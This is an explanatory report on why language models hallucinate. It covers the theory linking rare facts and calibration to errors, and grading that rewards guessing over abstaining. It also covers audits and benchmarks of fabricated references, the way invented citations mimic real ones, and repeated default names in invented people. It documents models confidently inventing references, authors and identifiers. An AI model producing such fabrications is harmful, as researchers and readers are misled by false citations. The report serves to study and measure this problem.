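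The bound can be close to the model's actual error rate, as in the example of a single birthday. A model that knows nothing about the person gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and mislabels the half of the test that contains the right one. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7 percent.

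The connection is useful because researchers already know much of what makes classification hard. Spelling has a pattern, so a classifier that has seen enough English can reject "Greatings" even if it has never seen that mistake. Knowing a million birthdays doesn't help with the next person's, because birthdays follow no pattern. Other tasks have a pattern that a model is badly equipped to use. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, perhaps because it processes pieces of words instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one.

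For arbitrary facts, the argument again depends on monofacts. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a *base model* (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. This version of the theorem allows for prompts and for training text in which the answer is "I don't know".

The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. The birthdays that appeared once serve only to estimate how often such people come up, so a model could recall all of them perfectly and still satisfy the theorem. The 20 percent figure is approximate, because the exact bound subtracts 2/364, the miscalibration, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, this leaves about 19 percent with a billion examples but only about 8 percent with a million.

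### Why references are a difficult case

The theory explains invented birthdays better than invented references. Most articles appear in several places, including the author's website, publication indexes and the reference lists of other articles, so few of them should be monofacts. Kalai and Vempala drew this conclusion too, and suggested that a model may lack the capacity to store so many references along with everything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the 2025 paper.

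Lu and Zhang's results suggest that a model may fail to learn a reference that appears five times, even though such a reference is not a monofact. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so the actual rate may be higher.

### Experimental tests

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough to control closely. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated, and as the monofact share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

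Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on artificial biographies. In one test on T5-Small, where the monofact share was about 28 percent, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training. The model became less calibrated, and its rate of false statements fell by roughly 40 percent. Its accuracy on direct questions held steady, but would have kept improving slightly without the repetition. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. The strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns treat it as qualitative. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the article for publication.

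Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two larger and newer models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose a chemical formula for a material with given properties. They then tested each model on materials that entered a public database after the training snapshot. Discoveries became more frequent as the monofact share rose from 0 to 100 percent, and the same happened in a second task with DNA sequences. For gpt-oss-20b, they also measured inventions on unseen materials from the training snapshot, and these increased along with discoveries.

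More varied training data could have explained the result, so they built more training sets, each with 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased with the monofact share. When they trained for three or five passes over the data, calibration worsened most at high monofact shares, and the increase in discoveries disappeared. These results support the general link but don't test the original bound directly. A monofact in the chemical task was a combination of elements that occurred once, and one combination can form several materials. A formula that fit the requested properties also earned no credit if it differed from the recorded answer.

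The evidence from Das and Srivastava is weaker. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of new sentences closely tracked the rate of supposed hallucinations. But the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, which tests coherence more than factual accuracy.

### Abstention and later training

A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses this example to argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and OpenAI's summary of the research, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, says that models can abstain when uncertain. The program says "I don't know" far more often than real text does, which makes it so miscalibrated that the paper's lower bound on errors becomes meaningless. A chatbot can therefore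 avoid inventing facts, but only if it stops matching the distribution of its training text.

Training after pretraining can move a model in this direction. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam and found that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on an exam differs from the kind in their theorem. Models also vary widely in how often they abstain. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models could answer "NA" when asked about made-up species, and their rates of fabricated answers ranged from 0.5 to 92 percent.

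### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining guessing to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can end up choosing a less cautious model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, getting more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

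The researchers didn't test this argument about incentives by training models under different grading rules. Kang and colleagues' experiment with rewards provides some direct support for it, because their model abstained more when it no longer lost points for abstaining.

The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L. This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50 percent confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75 percent when it is 3, and above 90 percent when it is 9.

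In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple precaution is worth taking. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The questions in the results below didn't mention the scoring.

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, with check | Score with penalty of 1, single answer | Score with penalty of 1, with check |
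|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 percent of questions, but a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score, even though the models weren't told about the penalty.

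Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how often it answers. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question explained the scoring, and all four models abstained more as the penalty increased. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, every model still scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better by never answering. Ordinary users rarely state a penalty, so the model has to judge how serious a mistake would be.

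## How closely do fabricated references match real ones?

Some of the references that models invent end up in scientific papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimate that papers added to these four collections in 2025 contain 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trend up to August continued through December.

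This is a statistical estimate, and the researchers didn't judge whether individual references were invented. Their program looked up each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, usually because of formatting errors or sources the databases didn't cover. The researchers attributed the excess over that earlier rate to language models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Fields on arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also tended to have a larger excess (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the attribution.

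Fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that authors accept a few bad suggestions among many good ones.

An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, gives much lower figures. It found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers, spread across 2,810 papers, according to a statement by the University of Eastern Finland, which took part. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*.

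The 4,046 fabrications make up about 0.004 percent of the references, roughly a sixtieth of the 0.27 percent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for the same archive. Timing explains part of the gap, because the lower figure averages over three years and the higher one covers a single month near the end of a steep rise. The method probably explains the rest. Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, and they estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabrications they missed, as the medical publication Practical Neurology notes. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they also used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. The lower figure is therefore best read as a count of clear cases. The team could not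 determine from the audit what caused the fabrications, and Topaz told Bove that not all of them came from AI.

Xu and colleagues checked suspicious references by hand in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences on AI and security. They confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 of the papers, or about 1 percent. The yearly rate stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 percent from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. Before ChatGPT existed, people were already producing invalid references at more than half the 2025 rate by misremembering titles and copying mistakes. One wrong title for a well-known paper called "AugMix" appears in 16 of the papers, apparently because a website's citation button supplied it.

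Published references have also been through some checking, mostly by authors. Journals remove few of the invented references that authors miss. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, about 85 percent of the invented references were still there. Researchers have to prompt models directly to see what they write before anyone filters it.

### How often models invent references on request

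Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no title in the databases or on the web that was at least 90 percent similar to its title, so a real title with invented authors counted as valid. Of the 331,809 references they extracted from the responses, 50.29 percent were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. A manual check of 400 references classed as invalid confirmed that 392 were.

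The researchers turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning for some of the requests, which had no consistent effect on the rate of invalid references. This is weak evidence about search, because they used a third-party service that may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

The rates also depend heavily on the task. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. About 42 percent of the 69,557 references failed verification, from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 29 percent, twice its rate in the other benchmark, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 34 percent, compared with 46 percent in the other benchmark. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained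 a formal reference.

The widest range of models appears in Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it without searching the web. They sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups:

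- In 55.4 percent, the title matched no paper in four databases, so they classed the reference as fabricated.
- In 30.9 percent, the paper was real and at least one identifier led to it.
- In 12.0 percent, the paper was real but no identifier led to it.
- In 1.7 percent, the model declined to answer.

The five models from 2026 did better, fabricating 35.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2 percent, partly because it declined 52.1 percent of the requests. Of the references it supplied, 21.3 percent were fabricated.

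### Format

Models usually produce the requested format whether or not the reference exists. In the test by Xu and colleagues, about 91 percent of responses followed the required data format exactly. Grok 4 followed it in 99 percent of its responses, although 80 percent of its references were invalid. However, the two models that broke the format most often also invented most of their references.

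Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested whether citation style affects error rates. They asked nine open-weight models, without search, for references on 50 computer science topics in eight styles, including APA, Chicago and IEEE, and checked 108,000 references. Every response had to use the same five labeled fields. In each field, the error rates for any two styles differed by less than four percentage points, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Because the fields were fixed, style could affect only how the models wrote the contents of each one, so a test with ordinary reference lists might find larger differences.

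Models also follow requirements about content, even when they give few real papers that meet them. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for references to support 144 claims, again without search. Some prompts required publication years within a given window, typically the five years up to 2025. At most 2.7 percent of references fell outside the window, but the share that the researchers could confirm as real fell from 23.5 to 1.9 percent for GPT-4o and from 38.1 to 11.9 percent for Claude Sonnet.

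When Zhao, Tang and Qian inspected the fabricated and unconfirmed references, they saw four recurring patterns, which they did not count:

- **Venue laundering** pairs a real journal or conference with a title that never appeared there.
- **Author bricolage** recombines surnames that sound right for the field into a group that never wrote the paper.
- **Identifier fabrication and omission** produces a DOI that has the right form but leads nowhere, or leaves the DOI out.
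- **Title drift** rewords a real title closely enough to seem familiar but too loosely for a database search to confirm it.

In the first two patterns, the parts of the reference may all be genuine, but they don't match each other. Title drift can produce an altered record or a wholly invented one, depending on whether the other fields still identify a single paper.

### Authors

Models get author names wrong more often than any other field. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in two of these tests. The first column shows the range across nine models, which were asked for 15 references at a time, and covers every reference they generated. The other two columns pool 26 models and cover only references to real papers.

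| Field | All references (Chen and colleagues) | Real paper with a working identifier (Topaz and colleagues) | Real paper without a working identifier (Topaz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3–13% | 52% | Not reported |
| Title | 11–40% | Correct by definition | Correct by definition |
| Journal or conference | 13–39% | 97% | 68% |
| Year | 22–41% | 96% | 65% |
| Identifier | 6–54% | Correct by definition | Wrong or missing by definition |

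Author lists are hard to get right partly because of their length, since one wrong name makes the whole list wrong. If a model got each of four names right 85 percent of the time, independently, it would get the whole list right only 52 percent of the time. But in the biomedical test, Topaz and colleagues found that incorrect lists typically began with the real first author and continued with invented coauthors. This is probably because other papers often mention a work by its first author alone, as in "Smith et al.", so training text repeats that name much more often than the others.

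A model can also be much better at finding a paper than at naming its authors. Claude Opus 4.6 supplied a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6 percent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6 percent. Within those references, Opus named the authors correctly 78.7 percent of the time and Sonnet 28.7 percent.

The first column of the table also shows that correct fields tend to occur together. Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of the nine models, got the authors right in 13.1 percent of references, the title in 40.2, the year in 40.6, the venue in 38.6 and the DOI in 53.5. If these successes were independent, all five fields would be right in about 0.4 percent of references, but they were all right in 8 percent. The model therefore seems to recall some records nearly whole and to guess most of the others. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a response and dropped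 sharply after that, which suggests that a model starts with the papers it recalls best.

A wrong list of authors can still have a realistic number of names. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, compared these distributions directly. They gave GPT-4o, without search, the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked it for as many references as each paper has. Of the 274,497 references it produced, 116,939 matched a database and 157,558 did not. The researchers could then compare the real reference lists with both the matched references and the unmatched ones, which were apparently invented. Their matching rule was strict, so some of the unmatched references were probably real papers.

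Real references mostly had two to six authors. GPT-4o's suggestions clustered at two or three overall, and those that matched existing papers clustered at one to three. The fabricated ones were also more likely to list the authors only as "et al.", at 4 percent against 1.5 percent for the existing papers. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, also without search, was asked to fill in missing references in 166 machine learning papers. Its suggestions had a median of two authors, compared with three in the real reference lists.

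Fabricated references in published papers show the same tendency to list small teams. In many fields the last author is the senior researcher, so the last author usually has more publications or citations than the first. Zhao and colleagues also found that this was true 12 percentage points less often in hallucinated references than in real ones.

### Titles and journals

Invented titles are closer in length to the titles in real reference lists than the titles of existing papers suggested by the same model are. In the GPT-4 experiment, titles in the real lists had a median of 62 characters, and suggested titles had a median of 58. Among the suggestions, existing papers had the shortest titles. GPT-4o also tended to suggest short titles, especially among existing papers.

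Algaba and colleagues point out that long titles are harder to learn and reproduce without a mistake. If a model misremembers a long real title badly enough, the database search fails and the reference is counted as invented. These errors may partly explain why invented titles have realistic lengths.

Similarity scores do not cleanly separate misremembered titles from invented ones. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.4 percent of references from published papers had a similarity of 0.9 or less to their closest match, compared with 50.3 percent of model-generated references. The scores for the generated references rose gradually instead of falling into two clusters, so the number counted as fabrications depends on where the threshold is set.

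Invented titles also fit the topic, perhaps slightly too well. Algaba and colleagues converted titles and abstracts into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, then measured how close each reference was to the paper that would cite it. Both the invented and the existing references from GPT-4o were much closer than random references from the same field. The invented ones were slightly closer than the existing ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model followed the abstract's wording too closely.

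Many different titles can fit the same gap. In 50 of the 69 passages that Topaz and colleagues used, the reference they removed was itself a fabrication from a published paper. The 26 models rarely reproduced it, and any reference they invented was generally new. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

The results for journals and conferences are mixed. GPT-4o's suggestions across all fields favored prestigious journals. *Nature* and *Science* ranked highly in both the real lists and the suggestions, but the large journal *PLOS ONE* was among the ten most common only in the real lists. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were in the top ten only for existing papers that GPT-4o suggested. In the machine learning experiment, by contrast, GPT-4's inventions were somewhat less concentrated in the leading conferences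 than the real references, and more of them fell into the category "Others". Even in that field, a venue outside the leading ones would be a poor test of whether any single reference was invented.

### Publication years

The year has the strongest relationship with whether a reference exists. Among the references that Xu and colleagues collected from 13 models, 27.61 percent of those dated 2000 were invalid. The share rose steadily to 98.75 percent for those dated 2025.

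These figures give the probability that a reference is invalid, given its year. The distribution of years among invalid references is a different quantity, because it also depends on how often the models write each year:

P(year | invalid) = P(invalid | year) × P(year) / P(invalid)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 references dated 2018, 500 of them invented, and 100 dated 2025, 99 of them invented. A reference dated 2025 is almost twice as likely to be invented as one dated 2018, but about five times as many of the invented references are dated 2018.

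In this benchmark, the number of fabricated references grew roughly exponentially with the publication year they gave, while the number of valid references declined after 2020. Xu and colleagues attribute that decline to the end of the models' training data. A model released in 2025 had seen few papers from that year, so nearly every reference it dated 2025 had to be a guess.

Experiments that change only the request support this explanation. Naser asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and 74.1 percent of the recent references failed verification, compared with 55.0 percent of the seminal ones. Both rates are well above the 42 percent for the whole dataset, so they presumably come from only some of the prompts. Still, all ten models did worse on recent work. Older papers have had more time to accumulate citations, which gives a model more chances to learn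 them.

Researchers cite plenty of recent work, so a lean toward recent years doesn't necessarily distinguish fabricated references from real ones. In the GPT-4o experiment, however, the suggested references across many fields were more recent overall than the real ones. The fabricated references caused this difference, since the suggested papers that exist had the same median year as the real lists.

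In machine learning, GPT-4 erred in the other direction, suggesting references older than those in the real lists. Its invented references matched the real distribution of years more closely than the existing papers it suggested did. Algaba and colleagues found similar patterns when they gave the machine learning papers to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the difference from the other experiment probably has more to do with the field than with the model. Machine learning researchers cite very new work, so a model that recalls mostly older papers will suggest older references than theirs. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that six models cited older papers than human authors did in language-processing research. Their result doesn't separate invented references from real ones.

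In both experiments by Algaba's group, the invented references were more recent than the existing ones the same model generated. Whether that makes them look more or less like a real reference list depends on how quickly the field moves.

### Identifiers

The part of a DOI that is unique to one article is hard for a model to predict. When Chen and colleagues asked nine models for 15 references at a time, eight gave a correct DOI in 6 to 30 percent of the references. The ninth, Qwen2.5-32B, did so in 53.5 percent, which the researchers attribute to its having memorized an unusually large number of identifiers.

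The same model got only 40.2 percent of titles right, so at least 13 percent of its references had a DOI that passed the check but a wrong title. Some of these references may have the correct DOI and a misremembered title. Others could have a real DOI that belongs to a different paper, if the check accepted any working DOI.

In the biomedical test, for example, one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart with a PubMed identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. Another gave a correct title on immunotherapy with an identifier for an economics paper. Topaz and colleagues counted these as real papers without a working identifier. PubMed identifiers are plain numbers, so an invented number in the right range will often belong to some paper, whereas an invented DOI is more likely to lead nowhere.

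Instructions can make models omit DOIs. When Zhao, Tang and Qian told models not to claim access to their training documents, the models left out DOIs more often or wrote "n/a". The share of references with a DOI fell most for the small Llama model, by 11.4 percentage points. With this instruction, the researchers could confirm fewer references from Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, and more were left unresolved (neither confirmed nor rejected). In a manual check of 35 unresolved references, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real.

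### Prominent authors and male names

Models also distribute credit differently from human authors. Zhao and colleagues studied this for fabrications in published papers by linking the author names in arXiv references to profiles of real researchers. They couldn't sort the references into real and invented ones, so they gave each unmatched reference a probability of being invented, based on how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its pre-ChatGPT level at the time. For example, if 1 percent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4 percent have none now, that probability is 0.4/1.4, or about 29 percent. They then used a regression to estimate how invented references differ from real ones in the same field and month. This method works only if ordinary errors have kept roughly the same rate and characteristics.

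Authors in invented references were 22.2 percent less likely to match a real profile, so many of the names seem to be invented or attached to the wrong field. The names that did match belonged to more prominent people, with 68.8 percent more publications and 58.3 percent more citations than authors in comparable real references. The matching method could exaggerate this difference, because a profile counted as a match only if the person's work was close in topic to the citing paper, and someone with hundreds of papers is more likely to have work close to any given topic.

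Male names were also more common, by 6.4 percentage points (7.6 percent in relative terms), which implies an increase from about 84 to about 91 percent. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

In its 2025 review of earlier work, however, *Who Gets Cited?* describes findings that gender, ethnicity and country biases are weaker in model-suggested references than in real ones, or even slightly corrected. It also cites a study in which the suggestions had realistic team sizes, unlike those from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These results cover all suggested references, whereas the audit covers fabricated ones that reached published papers, so the two don't directly conflict. But the results are a reason not to assume that every model favors male authors.

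The preference for prominent work is better established. Algaba and colleagues found that the existing papers GPT-4 suggested had a median of 1,326 more citations than the real references. About 90 percent of the existing papers GPT-4o suggested were in the most-cited 10 percent for their field and year, and over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent. An invented paper has no citation record, so it can show this preference only through its listed authors and journal. Zhao and colleagues found the same preference in the valid references of papers that also contained invented ones, which suggests that models supplied some of the valid references too.

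Real reference lists also reflect the people who wrote them. Researchers cite themselves and their colleagues, but the existing papers that GPT-4o suggested included fewer self-citations, even though the prompt named the authors. Liu and colleagues found that their six models cited people further from the authors' network of collaborators and cited other work less critically. Even so, the links between the existing papers in GPT-4o's lists resemble those in real lists. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) report in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* that the content of the references still differs.

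## Where do the names and quotations in fabrications come from?

A website that began as a Spanish-language guide to volcanoes now introduces Dr. Elena Vasquez, a volcanologist who spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo. An Elena Vasquez also teaches logic on a philosophy platform, works at a therapy clinic in Toronto and praises a cybersecurity product in a customer testimonial. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) collected these examples in *The Ghost Couple* and found no real person of that name in any of the jobs. The name suits the volcano site and many real people have it, so a reader would notice the repetition only by comparing many pages.

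### Names that recur together

Brzozowski and Chung asked nine versions of Anthropic's Claude, ten of OpenAI's GPT and one of Google's Gemini to invent people. They used one set of 30 prompts for a single person, such as a fictional marine biologist, and other sets for two or three people who work together. They sampled at temperature 1, so any lack of variety comes from the models' own probabilities rather than the temperature setting.

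Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in 66 percent of its answers about one person, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93 percent. GPT's most common name, Elara Voss, appeared in no more than 23 percent of any version's answers. When the prompt asked for two people, Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23 percent of answers, and Gemini paired Aris Thorne with Lena Petrova in 37 percent. GPT did not regularly pair Elara Voss with any other name. When the prompt asked for three people, Claude Opus 4 added Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo to Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 20 percent of answers.

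Two popular names will sometimes appear together by chance. Among Sonnet 4's answers about two people, 60 percent included Vasquez and 30 percent included Chen. If the names were chosen independently, both would appear in 18 percent of the answers, which is not far below the observed 23 percent. The evidence for a real link is stronger across all nine versions, where both names appear in 26 of 270 answers, about twice the 13 or so that independent choices would give.

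The table lists the versions by release date, from May 2025 to spring 2026.

| Claude version | Elena Vasquez, in answers about one person | Vasquez with Marcus Chen, in answers about two people |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 10% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
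| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

The pair almost disappears, while the single name falls, climbs back to 30 percent and falls again. With 30 prompts, one answer changes the result by about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. Brzozowski and Chung think the decline shows that Anthropic actively suppressed the names. They have no evidence from inside the company, and a change in training data could have had the same effect. Elena Rodriguez, a name that was common earlier, still appeared in 16 percent of Opus 4's answers but had disappeared by Sonnet 4.5.

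The name a model uses most also depends on the profession. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test by Jochen Voss, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred times to name a software developer and got Marcus Chen every time. The same model never used that name in their own prompts for one person, which mostly describe scientists. A model can therefore choose names that suit each profession but use very few names for each. In the terms used for publication years, its conditional distribution has the right center but far too little spread.

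### How narrow is the pool?

Fiction offers much larger samples. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. In the main experiment, each story had to include five given objects in a fixed order, and in the baseline condition the model could name its characters as it liked. The researchers measured concentration with what they call the Slop Ratio, the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

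SR = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of named characters, and cᵢ is how many of them have name i. If four of ten characters are called Elara, two are called Leo and the other four have unique names, the ratio is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 16 percent.

The average across models was 7.3 percent, which is what a pool of about 14 equally common names would give. It ranged from 1.4 percent for Qwen 3.5 9B, when shown the objects as pictures, to 18.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In about 200 stories, Gemini named 75 characters Elias, and Qwen 3.6 named 74 Elara. On average, a model's most common name went to 21 percent of its characters, and its five most common names went to 46 percent.

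Real first names are usually far more varied than those in the models' stories. Elara accounts for 18 percent of the characters in the English stories, whereas the most popular name in the U.S. birth records for 2008, Jacob, accounts for 0.7 percent. Since no name in those records is more common than Jacob, two babies picked at random would share a name at most about 0.7 percent of the time. Two characters picked at random from the English stories would share a name at least 5.7 percent of the time, counting only the five most frequent names. French and German show smaller gaps in the same direction. Spanish is an exception, since Maria accounts for 12.3 percent of the Spanish register and the leading name in the Spanish stories, Leo, for only 9.2 percent. These figures pool all the models, which hides some of the repetition within each one.

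The researchers compared the names in the stories with civil registers, not with human fiction. Fiction writers may also prefer unusual names, so some of the gap could come from the genre. The models weren't picking the most popular names, because none of the five names they used most in English is among the 100 most popular in the U.S. records. Only 52 percent of the characters in the English stories had a first name that appears in the U.S. list.

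Even so, the names partly adapt to the language. Any two languages shared few of their 50 most frequent names. Tiber, Gemma's most frequent name in English, did not appear in its Spanish or French stories, and Léa was common only in French. But Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five in all four languages.

### What happens when the usual names are off limits

In one condition, Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The models mostly avoided those names but repeatedly used other ones instead.

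| Model | Most frequent name, no restriction | Most frequent name, with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abenteurer (4) | Zorvath (78) |

On average, the list cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3 to about 1.6 percent. The researchers compare its effect to squeezing a balloon and write that the new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones, which is true of some models. For Llama, the chance rose. Without the list it rarely named anyone ("Abenteurer" is just German for "adventurer"), and the list seems to have prompted it to start.

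The replacement names were also less realistic. In English, the share of characters with a first name in the U.S. list dropped from 52 to 20 percent, and in German, the share with a name in Berlin's register of newborns dropped from 43 to 9 percent. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not significantly change the repetition.

A much more effective method had the model write the story with placeholders, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A program chose among the sets and rejected names that had already become frequent, which reduced the chance of a match to 0.4 percent. Without the penalty for frequent names, the chance was still only 0.8 percent. The models can evidently produce many more names than they normally do, so the small pool reflects which names they tend to produce by default.

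Pretraining alone should lead a model to use names in their real proportions, so later training is probably part of the explanation. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which human raters preferred familiar text. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to favor typical answers. They also cite Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, who traced a recurring story about Elias in a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

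For the name Aris Thorne, Brzozowski and Chung point to Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 descriptions of science fiction books. This could explain the surname, but Laforge did not find the full name "Aris Thorne". Other proposed origins are guesses, such as the idea that Elara Voss comes from Lilian Voss, a *World of Warcraft* character.

### From fiction to records

Both studies asked for fictional people, so no answer could be false. They show which names a model defaults to when the prompt doesn't suggest anyone in particular. A request for a real reference does, because its topic is associated with actual researchers. The invented *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* article, for example, lists three real psychologists as its authors. We therefore can't infer from fiction how often Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen turns up in fabricated references. Names in fiction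 may also be more exotic than those in fabricated references, since "Elara" fits science fiction better than a bibliography.

Brzozowski and Chung found some of the same names in material that looks like scientific publishing. Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, lets anyone with a free account upload a paper and receive a working DOI. The researchers searched it for two journal titles that have no exact match in Crossref, the main registry of journal articles, and found 1,655 records attributed to them. The titles were *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*.

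The volume and issue numbers in the records are consistent with one another. The stated publication dates run from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that 99 percent of the papers were registered in March and April 2026. Somebody backdated these papers, so they are not the accidental inventions of a chatbot user who trusted a reference list. Nobody observed how the text or author names were produced, but the upload rate, about 25 a day for two months, suggests that a program produced them.

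Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 records. Brzozowski and Chung say they had not searched for that name, but the result is less surprising because they chose the two journals after seeing the journals' titles in papers by their recurring names. Vasquez is the only one of the most frequent authors who stood out in their tests of the models. Liam Chen is next, with 74 records, and eight Italian-sounding names appear on exactly 17 records each, which looks like a program working through a list. So one of Claude's default names reached the repository, but the rest of the author pool came from somewhere else.

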